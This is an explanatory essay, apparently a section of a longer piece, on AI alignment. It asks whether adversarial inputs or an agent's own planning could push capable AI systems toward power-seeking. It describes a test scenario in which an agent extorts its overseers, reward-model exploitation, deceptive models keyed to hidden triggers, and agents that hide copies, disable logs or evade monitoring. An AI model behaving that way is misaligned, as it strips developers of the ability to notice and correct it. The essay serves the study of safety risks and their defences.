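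There is less evidence that inputs can make capable agents seek power than there is for the earlier premises. In 2023 *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found no public example of misaligned power-seeking in an AI system, and called the overall evidence "concerning but inconclusive". Several researchers interviewed for it said that experiments contributed only a small part of their concern. However, the review cited early experiments in which larger language models, and those with more training on human feedback, were more likely to express a desire to gain power or avoid shutdown. The review predates the agents now in use, so its failure to find an example is weak evidence about them.

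Testers have since built situations that tempt an agent to seek power. In one scenario from *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), an agent has to extract a critical archive on a computer with very little processing power, storage or access. The testers look for extortion, in which the agent encrypts the archive, deletes the readable original and leaves a note demanding greater privileges in return for the data. This input is adversarially selected because the testers designed the situation to bring out the failure. The scenario shows what power-seeking under attack might look like, but before drawing conclusions about deployed agents, we would need to know how often models behave this way and have some reason to think they believed the situation was real.

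The third premise requires only that some failures be of this kind, so a low rate could be enough. Suppose attackers succeed against a widely used agent 200 times a day. If one success in 10,000 made the agent seek power, this would happen every 50 days. At one in 10 million, it would happen about once in 137 years. A developer could narrow this range by paying testers to try to make the agent seek power in a sealed environment, instead of only trying to extract forbidden information from it.

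### How much damage one failure could do

FAR.AI accepts that even an agent that starts seeking power will usually fail, because it lacks the means to get far. It does not expect the exploitation of AI systems to cause catastrophes directly. It worries more that an exploitable system would be unable to hold back other, misaligned systems, and that exploitable models would spoil the training of more capable ones.

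In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith uses "input" to mean an AI's whole situation, including its history and the options open to it, which is broader than his 2021 definition. His "dangerous inputs" are those that give the AI a genuine option to go rogue. Developers can't safely test an AI on them because a single failure could be catastrophic. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

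An attacker can usually supply only text, while the system's dangerous options come from access that other people gave it. If the system has no dangerous options, a successful attack produces a failed attempt that the developer can study. The developer can also safely test hostile text on a copy of the system in a sealed environment. But the developer can't be sure that the system would respond the same way if its options were real, and Carlsmith doubts that people could reliably fool an AI more intelligent than themselves with fake options.

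Carlsmith gives an example of how safe tests can still be informative. Suppose that an AI could always do its tasks better by pressing a button that gives it more computing power, and that its developers train it not to. They have never tested it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They could exclude fans of several other teams from training, check that the AI doesn't press the button with them either, and reasonably expect the same with Dolphins fans. Carlsmith thinks this inference works if the AI is not trying to mislead its developers, but he warns that the move to dangerous inputs may differ from any change they can study safely.

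Attackers also weaken the inference by searching for inputs that cause failures. Nobody picked Dolphins fans because the AI fails with them, but an attacker would try one team after another until one worked. Copies of a model share the same weights, so an input that works on one copy will probably work on many others in similar situations. The "one failure" in the fourth premise could then be thousands of failures at about the same time.

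### Whether a system's own planning acts as an attacker

Some alignment researchers argue that a capable agent would face an adversary even if no outsider could reach it. They imagine an agent with a *value function*, which scores possible outcomes, and a planner, which searches for the actions that lead to the highest score. Training can't make every score correct. Suppose the developer wants diamonds, but the value function scores a fake diamond just as highly, and nobody could make such fakes during training. If fakes later become possible and take far fewer resources to make, making them will earn a far higher score, so an agent acting on its values will make fakes. On this view, the value function has to withstand attack because the planner constantly searches for outcomes that the function overrates.

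Others reply that wanting diamonds is different from wanting a high score. A person who wants a million dollars doesn't usually make plans to convince himself that he already has it. Training rewarded and so strengthened the agent's habits of finding out where diamonds come from and getting some. It never rewarded looking for loopholes in the agent's own idea of a diamond. Since making fakes takes different steps from making diamonds, an agent looking for diamonds would be unlikely to make fakes by accident. This reply draws on *shard theory*, which describes an agent's values as a collection of tendencies that training has strengthened.

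Supporters of the reply compare the agent to a program that generates realistic pictures of faces. A second program scores how much a picture looks like a face. Searching all possible pictures for the highest score would probably turn up meaningless noise that the second program scores wrongly. But if we generate 10,000 faces and keep the five with the highest scores, we should still expect five faces, because the first program almost never produces anything else. An agent's habits of thought would limit its plans in the same way, so its value function would rarely judge the strange cases that it gets wrong.

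Others doubt that habits would limit an intelligent agent for long. A person who cares about saving lives may decide to preserve people's brains so that computers can one day simulate their minds, although nothing in human evolution rewarded that idea. An agent that can think of opening a printing shop to make money can also think of printing counterfeit notes. If its value function doesn't score counterfeiting lower, something else has to rule it out, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the plans the agent failed to think of were exactly those its developer would reject.

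Both sides accept that an agent would need an extremely reliable value function if it scored every possible plan and carried out the highest-scoring one. They disagree about whether capable agents will work like that. Developers have reason to build agents that search widely, since wide searches find good plans as well as bad ones. But an agent that knew its judgment was unreliable in strange cases could choose to avoid those cases.

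An agent's planner differs from an outside attacker in ways that matter to the four-premise argument. The planner improves as the agent does, and no filter or access rule can keep it out. It also influences which inputs the agent receives, because where the agent goes affects what it sees. If the planner finds a flaw in the agent's values, the resulting behaviour is plainly misaligned, whereas an outside attacker may merely have deceived the agent. So if the pessimists are right, keeping hostile people away from a system would not protect it. If the optimists are right, the argument depends on outside attackers, and even the optimists agree that a public chatbot must withstand users trying to break it.

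### When one model trains or checks another

FAR.AI is mainly concerned with developers' use of models to train and check other models, where a search for flaws certainly happens. The best-known example is a *reward model*, which learns from people's judgments to predict which replies they would approve of. Developers then train the main model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad reply, the training makes such replies more common.

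The optimists' reply about habits is less reassuring here, because training adjusts the main model towards whatever scores well, whether or not the model aims to fool the reward model. Reward models for text have given high scores to gibberish, and developers have had to add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates several methods by how easily the main model could exploit its helper and how strongly each method encourages it to do so. FAR.AI calls these ratings subjective.

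| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI systems help people to judge work too difficult for them alone | Medium | High | High |
| Training the main model to imitate examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeatedly training a model to imitate a team of its own copies | High | Low | Medium |
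| Using the helper only to inspect the finished model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation is among the safer methods because it rewards the model for matching examples, so the model has little to gain from fooling anyone. But it generally limits the model to about the level of the people it imitates. Inspection is also among the safer methods, as long as developers don't keep changing the model until it passes. A company that has spent a lot of money on a model is unlikely to abandon it after one failed inspection, and each new attempt is another chance of producing a model that passes without being any better.

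The helper has to see the main model's work, so developers can't solve this problem by keeping the models apart. FAR.AI recommends *fault-tolerant alignment*, meaning methods that still work when some of the models involved have weaknesses. Developers could use several helpers that work in different ways, so that one exploit doesn't work on all of them. They could also periodically return the main model to an earlier version and retrain it with the latest helper. The helper would then only have to avoid being exploited repeatedly in the same way, and a large difference between the two training runs would be a sign that the model had exploited the earlier helper.

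FAR.AI's argument supports a narrower conclusion than the four premises do. It gives good reason to expect that weak helpers will produce flawed models, but the flaws need not include seeking power. Carlsmith points out that rewarding an AI for cheating on its tasks might teach it to cheat without making it try to take over the world, and he regards the question as open.

### Searching for failures that nobody can write down

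Adversarial training needs an input on which the system fails, and testers may be unable to produce one. RSA-2048 is a very large number whose factors nobody has published. Proposed factors would be easy to check, but nobody is known to be able to find them. A deceptive model could behave well until it saw the correct factors, which somebody may publish one day. The trigger could also be text dated after its training.

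*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops a proposal by Paul Christiano for dealing with such cases. Instead of looking for an input, the attacker looks for a description of inputs, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Let $\alpha$ be a description. The probability that the system fails on an input it receives in deployment must be at least

$$P(\alpha)\times P(\text{failure}\mid\alpha),$$

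where $P(\alpha)$ is the probability that the input fits the description. If 1% of inputs fit and the system fails on half of those, it fails on at least 0.5% of all inputs. The attacker looks for the description that makes this product as large as possible, and the developer trains the system to make it small. If a description fits every failure and nothing else, the product equals the true failure rate.

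Only unacceptable behaviour counts as a failure here, so the method would not penalise an honest mistake. Christiano's version had to forbid descriptions such as "inputs that would make the system want to kill everyone", because no system could be expected to behave acceptably on such inputs. Hubinger's version can allow them, because it takes into account how likely the inputs are.

$P(\text{failure}\mid\alpha)$ is hard to estimate without an input to test, so someone has to judge what the system would do by examining how it works inside. Hubinger suggests giving this job to a stronger combination of people and the model itself. Because the model's help may not be trustworthy, one option is to use an earlier version that the developers already trust. The judge should also assume that an opaque model may be dangerous until it has enough evidence to conclude otherwise. Hubinger concludes that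 this approach is unlikely to work without much better ways of understanding models' internals.

Outside attackers also complicate the other term in the product, $P(\alpha)$. If somebody published the factors of RSA-2048 and people learned that these numbers made a particular system misbehave, the share of its inputs containing them would rise at once, and any estimate of $P(\alpha)$ from ordinary traffic would be out of date.

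### Tolerating failures that are small and repairable

A system doesn't have to withstand every attack if the attacks that succeed do little harm. FAR.AI gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward model gives 1 point for reaching the destination and −10 for a crash, but mistakenly gives 3 points for circling the block when someone has put certain stickers on the road signs. An attacker with the right stickers can waste the passengers' time but can't make the car prefer a crash. FAR.AI suggests that most of an AI system's small decisions are similarly low-stakes, but that its willingness to accept correction is high-stakes.

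Hubinger offers a way to calculate how much it helps if a disaster takes several failures instead of one. Suppose that a system has behaved acceptably in all of $n$ tests and will then face $m$ inputs of the same kind in deployment. If we began by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the probability of at least one failure in deployment is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

Under the same starting assumption, the probability of at least $k$ failures is about $\left(\frac{m}{n+m}\right)^k$ when $n$ and $m$ are large. The table shows the results for a system that passed a million tests.

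| Inputs in deployment | Disaster takes one failure | Disaster takes two | Disaster takes three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 100,000 | 9% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 1 million | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 10 million | 91% | 83% | 75% |

Tolerance makes an enormous difference while the system has been tested many more times than it has been used, but very little once it has been in use for a long time. The starting assumption is pessimistic, as Hubinger notes, so the real risk may be lower throughout.

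An attacker invalidates the calculation, which assumes that test and deployment inputs are of the same kind. Once he finds an input that works, he can send it again, so three failures may take him hardly more effort than one. Tolerating failures then depends on someone noticing the first one and repairing the system before he repeats it. Repair can also come too late. Cline closed the flaw in its agent before the attacker used the stolen credential, but apparently after he had stolen it.

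Power-seeking is the hardest failure to tolerate because it can stop developers from fixing it. An agent that hides copies of itself or disables the logs makes its failure harder to notice, and the developer's corrections may reach only the copy she knows about. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes problems that developers can see from those that an AI hides. He thinks there is some room for error if an AI sometimes disobeys harmless instructions, since it may still refuse to do anything catastrophic, but much less if the AI is pretending to be aligned while it waits for a chance to act.

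The behaviours that would prevent repair are few and fairly easy to recognise. Carlsmith's examples of rogue behaviour include evading human monitoring, escaping from the developer's computers and sabotaging research, and he thinks ordinary instructions can rule out most of it. A developer can also block some of it outside the model. If an agent's account has no permission to change its own logs or start programs on other machines, an attacker who takes over the agent must also find a weakness in the surrounding computer system to make the failure permanent.
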